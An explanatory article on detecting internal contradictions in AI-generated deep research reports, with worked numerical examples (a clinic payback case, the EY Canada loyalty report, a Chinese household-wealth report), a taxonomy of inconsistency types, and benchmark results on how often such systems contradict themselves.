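# Detecting internal inconsistencies in AI-generated analyses and recommendations

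## What counts as an internal inconsistency in an AI-written report?

An internal inconsistency is a set of statements in one document that cannot all be true under the document's own definitions. For example, a contract may give two end dates for the same lease, or an annual report may print a total that doesn't match the sum of its rows. Auditors, lawyers and reviewers of scientific papers look for these errors because they can lose people money and damage reputations, but the search is slow. Financial experts interviewed for *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) estimated that checking the tables in one financial report takes four hours on average.

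Language models now write reports of the same kind. A language model is a program that, after training on a very large body of writing, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A deep research report is a long, cited report that a language model writes after searching and reading many sources, usually to answer an open question such as whether to enter a market. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that writes these reports. Its first component searches the web and draws up an outline with notes on the sources, others find images and draw charts, another writes the text section by section, and the last merges the reference lists. People act on these reports much as they would on an analyst's work. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) therefore ask in *ReportLogic* whether a reader can trace, understand and verify how such a report reaches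 its conclusions.

### The clinic report

In an invented case, a medical clinic asks a deep research system whether to buy new appointment-scheduling software, and the system's report recommends the purchase. The summary gives a payback period (the time until the savings equal the cost) of 14 months. Section 2 gives the cost as $600,000, and Section 4 gives the savings as $30,000 a month.

Each figure is believable, and so is each pair of figures. Any two of them simply fix the third.

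| Figures the reader accepts | What the third figure would have to be | Figure in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of $600,000, savings of $30,000 a month | Payback of 20 months | 14 months |
| Cost of $600,000, payback of 14 months | Savings of about $42,900 a month | $30,000 a month |
| Savings of $30,000 a month, payback of 14 months | Cost of $420,000 | $600,000 |

The three statements cannot all be true, because 600,000 / 30,000 is 20. This is a joint inconsistency, an inconsistency among three or more statements, any two of which are compatible. A reader who compares the summary with section 2, and then with section 4, will find nothing wrong until they do the division. This happens in real reports too. Zhao and colleagues found a report on Chinese household wealth in which the shares for the different social strata add up to more than 100%. Distance between the statements makes the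 fault harder to see. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research in which people struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar, informative texts, especially when the conflicting passages were far apart.

Each of the three figures is a claim, meaning one checkable statement taken from a report, with its subject, quantity, unit, date and scope. "Savings of $30,000 a month" is a complete claim only if it is clear who saves the money, starting when, and before or after which costs. A claim is decisive if correcting it would change the recommendation. Whether the payback period is decisive depends on how long the clinic is willing to wait to recover its money.

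### How strict a standard to apply

The word "cannot" in the definition can be read strictly or loosely. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) describe a strict logical standard, under which two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. They thought this too narrow to be useful and preferred a looser standard, under which the two need only be extremely unlikely to be true together. In their example, one sentence says that Sally sold a boat to John and the other that John sold a boat to Sally. Both could be true if there were two boats or if John sold the same boat back, but most readers would assume someone had mixed up the buyer and the seller.

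The strict standard is hard to apply to a report because a determined reader can nearly always imagine a missing detail that makes the text consistent. For example, if the seller of the scheduling system gave the clinic a $180,000 rebate, the net cost would fall to $420,000 and the payback period would be 14 months after all. Ma and colleagues address this problem with a rule for an LLM judge, a language model used to grade or compare texts. The judge is to take the statements at face value within the report's own context, and to count a contradiction if they cannot all be true and the report gives no explanation, condition or update that resolves the conflict. Under this rule, a rebate would resolve the contradiction in the clinic report only if the report mentioned it. It seems right to expect the report to supply the explanation, since the clinic's managers have only the report and cannot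 tell a missing rebate from an arithmetic error.

A tension falls short of this standard but still deserves a reader's attention. It consists of two statements that can both be true but support different conclusions, and that the text never reconciles. For example, a market report might state that sales are growing by 20% a year and that two of the three largest suppliers have withdrawn. The first fact is a reason to enter the market and the second is a reason to stay out. If the report recommends entry without weighing them against each other, it leaves the reader to do the weighing, which is the report's main purpose. A reasoning-conclusion mismatch occurs when the stated analysis supports one option and the stated conclusion gives another, as would happen if the analysis in this example plainly favoured staying out but the report still recommended entry.

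### Truth, omission and repeated runs

A report is internally consistent if its statements don't contradict one another, even if some of them are false. Suppose someone corrects the clinic's summary to 20 months, so that the three figures agree. If the seller's real price is $900,000, the report is still wrong, and rereading it won't reveal the error. Statements can also contradict one another when they describe invented things, as when a fictional heroine's age conflicts with her year of birth. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for consistency in long stories written by language models, with five categories of error and 19 subtypes.

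A conflict between two claims does show that at least one of them is not true, as the logic text *Recognizing Inconsistency and Contradiction* notes, and the same holds for a larger set of conflicting claims. It does not show which claim is wrong. In the clinic report, the error may be in the payback period, the cost, the savings or more than one of these. Lovering and colleagues limit their test to finding inconsistencies because resolving one often takes information from outside the document.

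Good citations don't guarantee consistency either, because sources disagree. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions across English Wikipedia. One of their examples is the French dukedom of Châtellerault, which dates from 1515, but a table elsewhere in the encyclopedia places it 23 years earlier. An ordinary fact-check stops when it finds a passage that supports the claim, so it could pass either date. A report that took one date from each page would have a supporting citation for both and still contradict itself.

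An omission is a different fault from an inconsistency. If the clinic report left out the cost of training the staff, the recommendation might be poor, but the omission would not contradict anything in the report. Ma and colleagues score the two faults separately, using one measure that counts contradictions and another that compares the report with a checklist of what the user asked for. But Lovering and colleagues' category of "structural" inconsistencies includes both wrong references to tables and the absence of expected information. In one of their examples, a paragraph on part-time work directs the reader to Table 3, which covers occupations. That reference is an internal inconsistency because it conflicts with the table itself. Missing information does not fit the definition if nothing in the report indicated that it would be included.

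People also commonly call models, rather than documents, "inconsistent". Run-to-run consistency is how far repeated answers to the same prompt agree. If the clinic asked its question twice and received one report in favour of the purchase and one against, it would have good reason to worry, but each report could be free of contradiction. Conversely, ten runs could all repeat the same three incompatible figures. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for behaviour that changes between task settings and for models whose explanations of an answer do not match the reasoning that produced it. These are properties of a model's behaviour, and a reader with a single report cannot observe most of them.

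### Apparent contradictions that dissolve

Two figures that look incompatible may turn out to be answers to different questions. Four parts of a claim account for many such cases.

- **Date.** A death toll of 28 on Monday and one of 50 on Thursday can both be correct for the same disaster. de Marneffe and colleagues name updates of this kind as one of the two main sources of conflict between real texts, the other being parties with different views of an event.
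- **Denominator.** Patients miss 9% of appointments at a hospital, and 25% of patients missed an appointment last year. The first figure is a share of appointments and the second a share of people.
- **Scope.** A company has 4,000 employees and also has 11,000, if the smaller number is for Germany and the larger for the world.
- **Definition.** Unemployment stands at 4% if it covers only people looking for work, and at 7% if it also covers those who have given up looking.

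Semnani and colleagues found several more apparent inconsistencies when they examined the false alarms of CLAIRE, their system for finding contradictions in Wikipedia. The system mixed up people or places that share a name, and it flagged differences that came only from rounding or from the translation of a title. Rounding is worth checking early in any numerical case because the check takes a few seconds. It can explain why a report gives a payback period of 20 months when the exact result is 19.7, but not a discrepancy between 20 months and 14.

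Researchers disagree on whether conflicting opinions reported from different people count as contradictions. Semnani and colleagues' list of false alarms includes one person believing that the Earth is flat and another believing that it is round. In 2008, de Marneffe and colleagues marked such pairs as contradictions because someone comparing accounts of an event wants to know where they conflict. An example is eyewitnesses saying that a man jumped over a station turnstile and leaked documents suggesting that he walked in casually. The first view fits a single report better, because "Source A expects growth and source B expects decline" can be true even though the forecasts conflict. The report contradicts itself if it then relies on A's forecast as established in one section and on B's in another. If it only presents both forecasts and then makes a recommendation without addressing the conflict,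 it leaves a tension.

A difference in definition or scope resolves an apparent contradiction in a report only if the report states that difference. Semnani and colleagues class conflicts of definition as real inconsistencies, and these made up 10.6% of the 331 inconsistent facts in their dataset. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia whose articles use one term in two senses without saying so, and it is reasonable for a report too. If a report doesn't give a second definition of unemployment, a reader can fairly judge all its claims about unemployment by a single definition.

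### Precision, recall and kappa

Recall and precision measure how well a check detects inconsistencies. Recall is the share of real inconsistencies that the check finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real inconsistencies. Both are needed, because a check that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall but would not separate the inconsistencies from the rest of the report. If a report contains ten inconsistencies and a check raises eight flags, six of them correct, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%.

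Precision and recall can change separately, as an early system by de Marneffe and colleagues shows. It compared pairs of short texts and at first raised many false alarms over pairs that described different events or things. For example, a statement that a moon of Pluto is 25 miles across might seem to contradict one that Titan has a diameter of 5,100 kilometres. When the researchers added a filter for such pairs, precision rose from 55% to 62%, while recall fell from 33% to 32%.

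Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing how many inconsistencies there are in total. Lovering and colleagues had financial experts plant one in each document so that they could count how many a model found. Measuring precision requires someone to judge each flag. In Semnani and colleagues' random sample of 700 Wikipedia facts, CLAIRE flagged 44 and people confirmed 23 of those, a precision of about 52%.

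Lovering and colleagues argue that even a check with low precision can help, because inconsistencies are often "hard to find but easy to verify". The record of their own graders is less encouraging. Financial experts sorted a model's flags into real, not real and unsure, and agreed with one another on 58.8% of them. Part of that agreement would have come about by luck, and kappa is the usual way to allow for it. It measures agreement between raters beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level:

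kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance can be large. Two graders who each answer "real" nine times in ten, without reading anything, will agree on 82% of items, but their kappa will be 0. The financial experts' kappa was 0.31, which implies that they would have agreed on about 40% of the flags by chance. Two of the researchers graded flags on computational linguistics papers and did slightly better, with 67.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.38. Both groups then resolved their disagreements by discussion.

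Zhao and colleagues found something similar with deep research reports. Three trained annotators compared pairs of reports on eight aspects of logical quality, with detailed instructions written for each pair. Kappa was 0.42 for internal consistency and at least 0.68 for every other aspect. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because kappa tends to fall when nearly all the verdicts are the same, and in many pairs the annotators perhaps noticed no contradiction in either report. This explanation fits the financial experts less well. They chose among three verdicts, and their chance agreement was 40%, not far above the 33% that an even spread would give. Their low kappa therefore looks more like real disagreement about what counts as an inconsistency.

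## What kinds of inconsistency occur?

A wrong total in a table and a statistic attributed to two different sources may both look like internal inconsistencies, but readers find them in different ways and can be much surer that the total is an error. The classification below sorts inconsistencies by what conflicts with what. Four of its examples come from FIND, a benchmark for which Lovering and colleagues had financial experts plant errors in company filings, bond disclosures, labour-market reports and similar documents. The other three come from a report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes that the accounting and consulting firm EY Canada published in late 2025. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* documents that report's errors page by page.

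| Kind | What conflicts | Example | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Figures that should satisfy a sum, ratio or average | A school district's total is 5,155 pupils, but the rows above it add up to 5,208 | FIND |
| Definitional or scope | One term or figure that covers different things in different places | $200 billion is the whole market in loyalty points on one page and only the unredeemed points on another | EY Canada |
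| Temporal | Dates, periods or the order of events | Fraud attacks rose by 89% "since 2019" on one page and from 2018 to 2019 on another | EY Canada |
| Attribution | The origin of a statement or figure | A 72% statistic comes from one company on page 6 and from another on page 11 | EY Canada |
| Logical | Statements whose meanings exclude each other | Revenue due in more than a year counts as a short-term liability | FIND |
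| Structural | A reference and its target | A paragraph on part-time work points to a table of occupations | FIND |
| Text against table or chart | A sentence and the table or chart it describes | A sum is $32,813,163 in the text and $38,813,163 in the table | FIND |

These kinds overlap. The $200 billion example is a conflict of scope, but proving it requires division. When a case fits two rows, the more useful label is the one that shows a reader what to compare.

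### Figures that don't add up

The school district's table gives pupil counts for five age groups in each of four years, with a total for each year. The totals for the three later years are correct, but the 2019–2020 total is 53 lower than the sum of its age groups. The error could be in the total or in one of the counts, since lowering the elementary, middle or high school figure by 53 would also make the table add up and look plausible. This is a joint inconsistency among six figures, the five counts and their total.

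Errors that nobody planted can involve many more figures than planted ones. Lovering and colleagues also collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found inconsistencies during their work, mostly in long tables. On average, it took 19 separate passages, most of them single table entries, to show that one of these reports was inconsistent, compared with about five for a planted error.

Language models make the same mistake in running text, where no row marked "total" prompts the reader to add. Zhao and colleagues found an example in a report on Chinese household wealth, where the shares add up to more than 100%. The user had asked for the income and finances of China's nine social strata, and for the size and spending power of the middle class. The table below gives the report's figures, with two columns added at the end to show two ways of reading the entry for stratum 5.

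| Stratum | Share of households in the report | Number of households in the report | Share if stratum 5 is 80 million households | Share if stratum 5 is half of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (upper middle class) | 1% | 3.2 million | 1% | 1% |
| 3 (ordinary middle class) | 10% | 32 million | 10% | 10% |
| 4 ("xiaokang", moderately well off) | 45% | 144 million | 45% | 45% |
| 5 (subsistence) | "the lower half of 75%" | 80 million | 25% | 37.5% |
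| 6–9 (basic survival) | about 25% | none | 25% | 25% |
| Total without stratum 1 | | | 106% | 118.5% |

The percentage and count given for each of strata 2, 3 and 4 imply a total of 320 million households. Stratum 5's 80 million households are 25% of that total, but half of 75% is 37.5%, so the entry is internally inconsistent. With either figure, the shares of strata 2 to 5 add up to more than 100%, and the report also gives stratum 1 a share.

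Under a third, charitable interpretation, strata 6 to 9 lie inside the "lower half". The shares would then total 93.5%, leaving room for stratum 1. But the lower half would contain 120 million households, or 40 million without strata 6 to 9, and either number still conflicts with the report's count of 80 million.

Zhao and colleagues blame the missing definitions as much as the numbers. The report never states whether the strata overlap, or whether every percentage is a share of all households. They suggest stating whether the strata are exclusive, using one denominator throughout and checking that the shares add up to 100%. Strata 2 to 4 make up 56% of households, or about 179 million. Even if the shares are read in the way that gives a total of 106%, at least 19 million households must be removed from some stratum. This matters for the user's question because a company that wants to know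 the size of the Chinese middle class cannot tell whether those households should be removed from its market.

### The EY Canada loyalty report

The authorship of the EY report is less certain. The 44-page *Points of Attack* credits two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero's claim that AI wrote the text is an inference from a scan of the text and from the report's errors, which include references to sources that GPTZero could not find, misattributed statistics and the contradictions themselves. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in alarming results, because it sells a tool for finding invented references and ends its article by inviting readers to try it. The article contains no response from EY.

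Contradictions are weak evidence that AI wrote a report, because analysts find them in ordinary financial reports too. But anyone with a copy of this report can compare its pages and see that they conflict, regardless of who or what wrote it.

**The $200 billion.** On page 4, the executive summary puts the global market in loyalty points at $200 billion and adds that 30–50% of the points go unused. On page 10, $200 billion is the value of the unredeemed points alone. If unredeemed points are at most half of all points, the whole market must be worth at least $400 billion, and if they are 30% of all points, it must be worth about $667 billion:

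200 / 0.5 = 400

200 / 0.3 ≈ 667

Conversely, a $200 billion market would contain between $60 billion and $100 billion of unredeemed points, so the amount on page 10 is at least twice what page 4 implies.

The figures could be consistent if $200 billion is the value of the points that companies issue in one year, while unredeemed points accumulate over several years. But under the face-value rule that Ma and colleagues give their judge, this explanation would resolve the conflict only if the report included it, and GPTZero's account doesn't mention that it did.

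Both versions have a source in the report's reference table, a Forbes article for the market as a whole and a McKinsey report for the unredeemed points. GPTZero found neither publication, but it did find the McKinsey entry, word for word, in a blog post that the financial technology magazine *Financial IT* had published six months earlier. The post also had a nearly identical sentence about $200 billion in idle points. It seems likely that the two figures came from different places and that nobody compared them.

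Page 6 gives 89% as the increase in attacks on loyalty programmes since 2019, but page 11 gives it as the increase from 2018 to 2019 and cites the Fraud Attack Index of Forter, a fraud-prevention company. GPTZero found that the index exists and partly confirms the version on page 11.

The two statements are not strictly incompatible, because attacks could have risen by 89% in one year and by a further 89% since, to about 3.6 times their 2018 level (1.89 × 1.89). But the same percentage in both periods would be a remarkable coincidence, and the pair is a contradiction by the looser standard of de Marneffe and colleagues. More probably, a person or program paraphrasing the statistic turned an increase that ended in 2019 into one that began in 2019. The difference would matter to a company deciding how much to spend on fraud prevention, because page 6 describes a recent rise and page 11 describes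 one that ended several years before the report came out.

**The 72% statistic.** The report also gives 72% as the share of loyalty programmes that have reported theft or fraud. Page 6 attributes the figure to a 2019 post by Paystone, a Canadian payment processor, and page 11 attributes it to an "NRF 2020 summary" from Forter. GPTZero counts this as a contradiction, but the case is weaker than the other two. GPTZero found the statistic on both companies' pages, so both attributions correctly identify a place where it appears. They conflict only if the report presents each company as the statistic's original source.

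The finding seems to come from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. Citing it under two names makes one finding look like two independent ones, and it is older than either attribution suggests. Comparing pages within the report would not reveal the Ipsos survey, but the change of source between pages 6 and 11 is a good reason to look for it.

Other AI-generated analyses can also repeat the errors in a report like this. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long companies take on average to detect loyalty fraud, all three drew on the EY report. A deep research report that used both page 4 and page 10 would repeat the contradiction over the $200 billion. If it used only page 10, it would be consistent on this point but would still contain a figure contradicted elsewhere in its source.

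### Statements that exclude each other

Some conflicts don't involve arithmetic. Deferred revenue, for example, is money that customers have paid for something a company has yet to deliver. A sentence in one of FIND's company filings lists it under short-term liabilities, but also says the company expects to recognise the revenue more than a year after the balance sheet date. Accountants normally treat such an obligation as short-term if the company will meet it within a year, so only a reader who knows this convention will notice that the sentence contradicts itself.

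The example is a borderline case under this definition. Lovering and colleagues exclude inconsistencies that a reader could confirm only with outside information, such as a value in a database, and the convention about short-term liabilities is also, in a sense, outside information. Including the example still seems right, because a company that prepares its accounts under standard rules has adopted the vocabulary of those rules. The one-year limit is therefore part of what the sentence means, whereas a value in a database would be a new fact. The distinction will not always be so easy to draw, which may be one reason financial experts disagree about which flags are real.

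Inconsistencies are plainer in policies and contracts. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 50 legal-style documents for a fictional aerospace company and insert contradictions into them. One type of contradiction is policy reversal, where, for example, one statement requires remote work and another forbids it. The two statements cannot both be true, though they could both be false if employees are free to choose.

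Their "process" type, which covers conflicting procedures, depends more on the wording. An instruction to submit a request through the HR portal conflicts with one to submit it by another route only if each is meant as the sole route. Similarly, saying that a rule "applies globally" contradicts saying that it "applies only to APAC" (the Asia-Pacific region) because of the word "only". Without it, the second statement would follow from the first. Many logical cases depend on short words like these ("only", "all", "never", "must"), which are easy to lose when a writer or a language model paraphrases a source.

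A mismatch between the analysis and the conclusion is a related fault, but it is not necessarily an inconsistency in this sense, because both can be true.

### References, tables and charts

The labour-market paragraph's reference to the wrong table is a structural inconsistency. Other examples are a citation number with no entry in the reference list and a mention of Figure 4 in a report that has three figures. Such faults seldom change a recommendation by themselves, but they prevent the reader from checking the claim that the reference should support, so a more serious error may go unnoticed.

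Deep research systems can introduce these faults when they assemble a report. In Ma and colleagues' system, the figures and citations in each section are first numbered from 1. A final component then renumbers them across the whole report and updates each mention in the text. If it changed a figure's number but missed a mention, that mention would point to a figure from another section.

Conflicts between text and tables are usually more consequential, because people tend to quote the sentence and leave the table alone. In the FIND example, the text puts an organisation's free cash for 2023 at $32,813,163, and the table beside it has $38,813,163. Only one digit differs. But the table also gives $38,970,525 for 2022, so the choice between the two figures decides what happened in 2023:

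| Figure for 2023 | Change from 2022 |
|---|---|
| $38,813,163 (table) | A fall of $157,362, or 0.4% |
| $32,813,163 (text) | A fall of $6,157,362, or 15.8% |

The organisation had a steady year according to the table, but according to the text it lost nearly a sixth of its free cash, and a lender might reasonably ask why. Someone who read only the prose would have no reason to suspect a conflict. This is the argument for treating conflicts between text and a table or chart as a separate kind of inconsistency, even though this one is also numeric.

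Charts can be harder to check against the text because a reader often has to estimate a value from the height of a bar. A well-written caption can also fail to match its figure, and Ma and colleagues correct for this in their evaluation. The judge sees each figure with its caption and scores the caption from 1 to 10 on three criteria. If any score is 6 or lower, the judge's own revision replaces the caption, because some later measures use captions in place of the figures. The mismatch still lowers the report's score for caption quality, but the later measures use the corrected caption.

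### How published schemes divide the same faults

Researchers who count inconsistencies draw the lines in other places, so their totals are not directly comparable. The rows below match only approximately.

| Kind | FIND | LegalWiz | TVIR evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Numeric | Numerical | Count of contradictions |
| Definitional or scope | Numeric or non-numeric | Specificity | Count of contradictions |
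| Temporal | Usually non-numeric | Temporal | Count of contradictions |
| Attribution | Non-numeric | Authority | Count of contradictions |
| Logical | Non-numeric | Policy reversal or process | Count of contradictions |
| Structural | Structural | No equivalent | Separate count of structural errors |
| Text against table or chart | Any type, with a separate label for where the evidence lies | No equivalent | For charts, mainly the measure of caption quality |

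FIND has three types of inconsistency. Numeric ones include wrong sums and averages. Non-numeric ones are conceptual or logical, such as a faulty analysis or a misuse of specialist knowledge. Structural ones include missing information and wrong references. Lovering and colleagues also label each case by whether the evidence lies in text, tables or both, how far apart the conflicting passages are, and how many passages it takes to show the conflict. Separate labels are tidier than a single list because the free-cash case can be both numeric and a conflict between text and table. However, the non-numeric type is very broad. It would probably include a wrong date, a wrong source and a misclassified liability, though a reader would look for each of them differently.

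Of the 375 planted inconsistencies in FIND's test set, 204 are numeric, 108 structural and 63 non-numeric. These counts don't measure how often such errors occur, because the researchers suggested a type for each document and the experts then planted what they could. Structural errors account for 33 of the 75 planted in non-fiction books but only 13 of the 75 planted in reports on forthcoming bond sales, perhaps because books have fewer tables of figures to alter. Professionals also wrote the documents, and the proportions could be quite different in reports by language models.

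LegalWiz has six types of inconsistency, and Mantravadi and colleagues illustrate each with pairs of statements. Their method also produces pairs. A model picks one factual sentence, writes a direct and confident contradiction of it, and works the contradiction into the document. This procedure would not produce the clinic report's three incompatible figures or the nine strata, where no two shares conflict but the sum of all nine is impossible.

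Clear-cut pairs are easier to judge. Annotators who labelled pairs of statements from the same document agreed on 96% of them, with a kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.31 for the financial experts who graded flags on real documents. Yet reviewers who read whole LegalWiz documents detected the planted contradiction in only 43% of cases. Both results fit the idea that a contradiction between two sentences is much easier to recognise when they are placed side by side than to find in a full document. They also suggest that some of the experts' disagreement came from the material, since real documents contain many borderline cases like the 72% statistic.

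The TVIR evaluation by Ma and colleagues converts the judge's count of contradictions into a score, without dividing them by kind. A report with no contradictions scores 100, one or two contradictions give 90, three or four give 80, and so on down to 10 for 18 or more.

This count excludes several related faults. A chart that conflicts with its cited sources affects a separate measure, which is closer to fact-checking than to internal consistency. Mixed citation formats and inconsistent terminology fall under writing quality, even though a term that changes form halfway through a report is sometimes the first sign that its meaning has changed. A third list covers structural errors, which the researchers divide into missing or inaccessible sources, numbering errors such as gaps and duplicates, and broken or incomplete components such as a figure that does not load. Only some of these, such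 as two different items both numbered 7, are internal inconsistencies. A statistic with no source is unsupported, but that alone does not make the report inconsistent.

Zhao and colleagues define inconsistency more broadly. They consider a report internally consistent if its definitions, premises and quantities remain compatible throughout, a definition that explicitly covers conflicts of scope. Their measure is coarser, because they compare reports in pairs and get a preference between the two rather than a count of inconsistencies.

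Neither measure accounts for whether a claim is decisive. On the TVIR scale, the clinic report would lose ten points for its impossible payback period, the same as if its only fault were giving two different founding dates for the software company.

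## Why do language models contradict themselves within one text, and how often?

The model may, for example, have written the clinic report's 14-month payback period before settling on a cost, or one component may have copied it from the seller's brochure while another calculated the savings from the clinic's accounts. These processes are fairly easy to describe because developers publish how their systems work. It is much harder to find out how many contradictions each one causes.

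### Writing without a record of commitments

A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the user's request and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. That text is normally the only record of what the report has claimed. If the report gives a project's cost as $600,000, nothing in this procedure stores that figure as a fact that later sentences must match. The figure affects a later payback period only if the model gives it enough weight at that point, and payback periods that were common in the training data also influence what the model writes.

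The basic procedure also has no step for revising earlier text. Once "14 months" is in the text, the rest must either fit that figure or contradict it. Many current systems have the model reason at length before answering, or add a round of revision, which gives it a chance to catch the error. But the model also writes this reasoning and revision token by token.

We know the models work this way because engineers built them to. The claim that the missing record causes contradictions is plausible but harder to prove. Some developers of story-writing systems have acted on this claim. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a system that plans a fixed outline, then writes each chapter from the outline and a separate record of the story's current state. After each chapter, another call to the model updates the record.

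### Figures without a calculation

A payback period is the cost divided by the savings, but a model can write one without doing the division. "14 months" is a natural way to finish the sentence whether or not it is the correct result.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible example. A user asked for evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year measurably affects its region. The resulting report quoted two ratios, 0.0114 jobs per departing seat for the smallest class of airport ("non-hub") and 0.005 for the next class ("small hub"), and then gave two job totals.

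| Departing seats | Jobs at 0.0114 per seat | Jobs at 0.005 per seat | Jobs in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,500 | 416 | 182.5 | 182.5 |
| 500,000 | 5,700 | 2,500 | 1,560 |

The second total matches neither ratio. The LLM judge that examined the report called the calculation internally inconsistent, and at face value it is.

However, the figure of 1,560 may come from a calculation. An airport with 500,000 passengers has about 250,000 departing passengers. If planes leave 80% full, those passengers need 312,500 seats, and 312,500 × 0.005 is 1,562.5. The model may have done this calculation correctly and failed to state it, or it may have written a plausible number that happens to fit. We can't tell which from the finished report, and this is a general problem with inferring causes from published errors. The explanation that models write figures without calculating them is therefore plausible,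 but the airport case doesn't prove it.

The design of some systems makes such errors more likely. In Ma and colleagues' deep research system, TVIR-Agent, one component draws charts by writing and running Python code. Another component writes the prose and has tools for searching and reading web pages, but Ma and colleagues don't mention a tool for calculation. A growth rate in a paragraph may therefore differ from the one in the chart beside it.

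### Summaries out of step with the body

A report's summary comes first, so a model that writes in reading order must state the conclusion before it writes the analysis. In the clinic report, the 14-month figure would then be a prediction of what Sections 2 and 4 would show. The prediction may be good if the model has already reasoned through the numbers, but the later sections can still contradict it.

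Writing the summary last avoids this problem, but the summary can still become outdated if the body is revised afterward. Suppose the first draft of the clinic report put the savings at $43,000 a month, which gives a payback period of 14 months. If a later check of the sources lowered the savings to $30,000 and nobody updated the summary, the three figures in the final report would be inconsistent, even though each had a reasonable basis when it was written.

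TVIR-Agent has no step that would catch contradictions, because its last component doesn't compare claims. But these are inferences from how systems work, and testing them would require varying the order of writing while keeping the model and sources the same.

### Sections written separately

Long reports often come from several calls to a model, each with a partial view of the document. TVIR-Agent's writing component receives research notes for the current section and the titles, summaries and subsection structure of earlier sections, but not their full text. If it were writing the clinic report, the $600,000 from Section 2 would reach Section 4 only if a summary or research note included it. The component can also run new searches when its notes are insufficient, so two sections may take their figures for the same quantity from different websites.

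Ma and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for this account. On their 100-point consistency scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.0 with web search through its developer's own interface and 76.2 inside TVIR-Agent. The two systems also differ in how they search and how much detail they put in a report, which could explain some or all of the gap. A better test would give the writing component the full text of the earlier sections and change nothing else.

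### Sources that disagree

A report can also contradict itself because its sources disagree, as probably happened with the $200 billion figure in the EY Canada report. This happens only if the model misses the conflict while reading, and there is experimental evidence that models do miss such conflicts.

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested whether models can detect conflicts in the material they receive. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents relevant to a question and passes them to the model along with it. The researchers took documents from an existing question-answering dataset and had a model, Claude 3 Sonnet, create contradictions. They ended up with 1,867 sets of documents, of which 700 contained no contradiction. The rest contained one of three types:

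- a document that contradicts itself (491 sets)
- two documents that contradict each other (356 sets)
- three documents, any two of which are compatible, that cannot all be true (320 sets)

They then asked four models whether each set contained conflicting information, once directly and once with an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | Recall, asked directly | Recall, step by step | Precision, asked directly | Precision, step by step |
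|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 29.6% | 56.6% | 90.1% | 95.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.6% | 34.4% | 91.3% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.5% | 19.8% | 91.6% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 30.1% | 81.2% | 69.9% |

Even the best combination missed 43% of the contradictions, though it wrongly flagged only about 34 of the 700 clean sets. Thinking step by step helped both Claude models but badly hurt the larger Llama model, so no single instruction would have fixed the problem. Most models also did worse when the contradiction concerned a minor sentence rather than the document's most important one. A conflict over a secondary figure is therefore more likely to go unnoticed in a report.

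Using step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3 Sonnet detected 83% of contradictions between two documents but only about 45% of those within a single document. No model detected more than 46% of that second kind. This is surprising because the contradictory sentence directly follows the original in the examples that Gokul and colleagues print. In one, a sentence says that a basketball player made a list of all-time top scorers, and the next says that the player did not.

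Gokul and colleagues conclude that models are better at comparing documents than at checking a single document for consistency. If so, a model checking its own draft may miss contradictions. But the wording of the question may explain part of the gap. "Do the documents contain conflicting information?" sounds like a question about conflicts between documents, and a model that interpreted it that way might not have reported a document that contradicts itself.

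The sets of three documents are joint inconsistencies, like the clinic's three figures. In the example the researchers gave the generating model, the Smiths always holiday somewhere tropical in winter, they ski every winter, and they take only one holiday a year. The data for this type are weak, which makes the models' scores on it hard to interpret. Two expert annotators found a contradiction in only 17 of the 40 sets they examined, compared with 84 of 100 for the other two types. In one set printed in the paper, the first two documents are identical, so no third document could create a joint inconsistency.

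The models tested are several generations old, and current ones would probably detect more conflicts. But the researchers told the models to look for conflicts, and a model writing a report without that instruction may miss some that it would have found if asked. The experiment also didn't have the models write reports, so it shows that models miss conflicts among their sources, but not how often a missed conflict leads to a contradiction in the text.

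### Contradictions per report

Ma and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of frequency. They gave nine deep research systems the same 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-5.2 count the contradictions in each report. They publish average scores rather than counts, but each step of ten points on their scale covers two possible counts, so it is possible to work back to a range. If a system loses 10 × L points on average, and L is at least 1, then

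2L − 1 ≤ average number of contradictions ≤ 2L

The upper limit assumes that no report contained more than 16 contradictions, because the scale is coarser beyond that point. For Manus-1.6, where L is below 1, the lower limit is L. The last column gives the judge's score for the depth and breadth of each system's analysis.

| System | Consistency score | Implied contradictions per report | Score for analysis |
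|---|---|---|---|
| Manus-1.6 | 92.4 | 0.8–1.5 | 62.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking DeepSearch | 89.2 | 1.2–2.2 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 88.5 | 1.3–2.3 | 63.9 |
| Genspark Deep Research | 84.6 | 2.1–3.1 | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | 84.0 | 2.2–3.2 | 70.5 |
| TVIR-Agent with Qwen3-Max | 83.0 | 2.4–3.4 | 67.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 80.9 | 2.8–3.8 | 70.6 |
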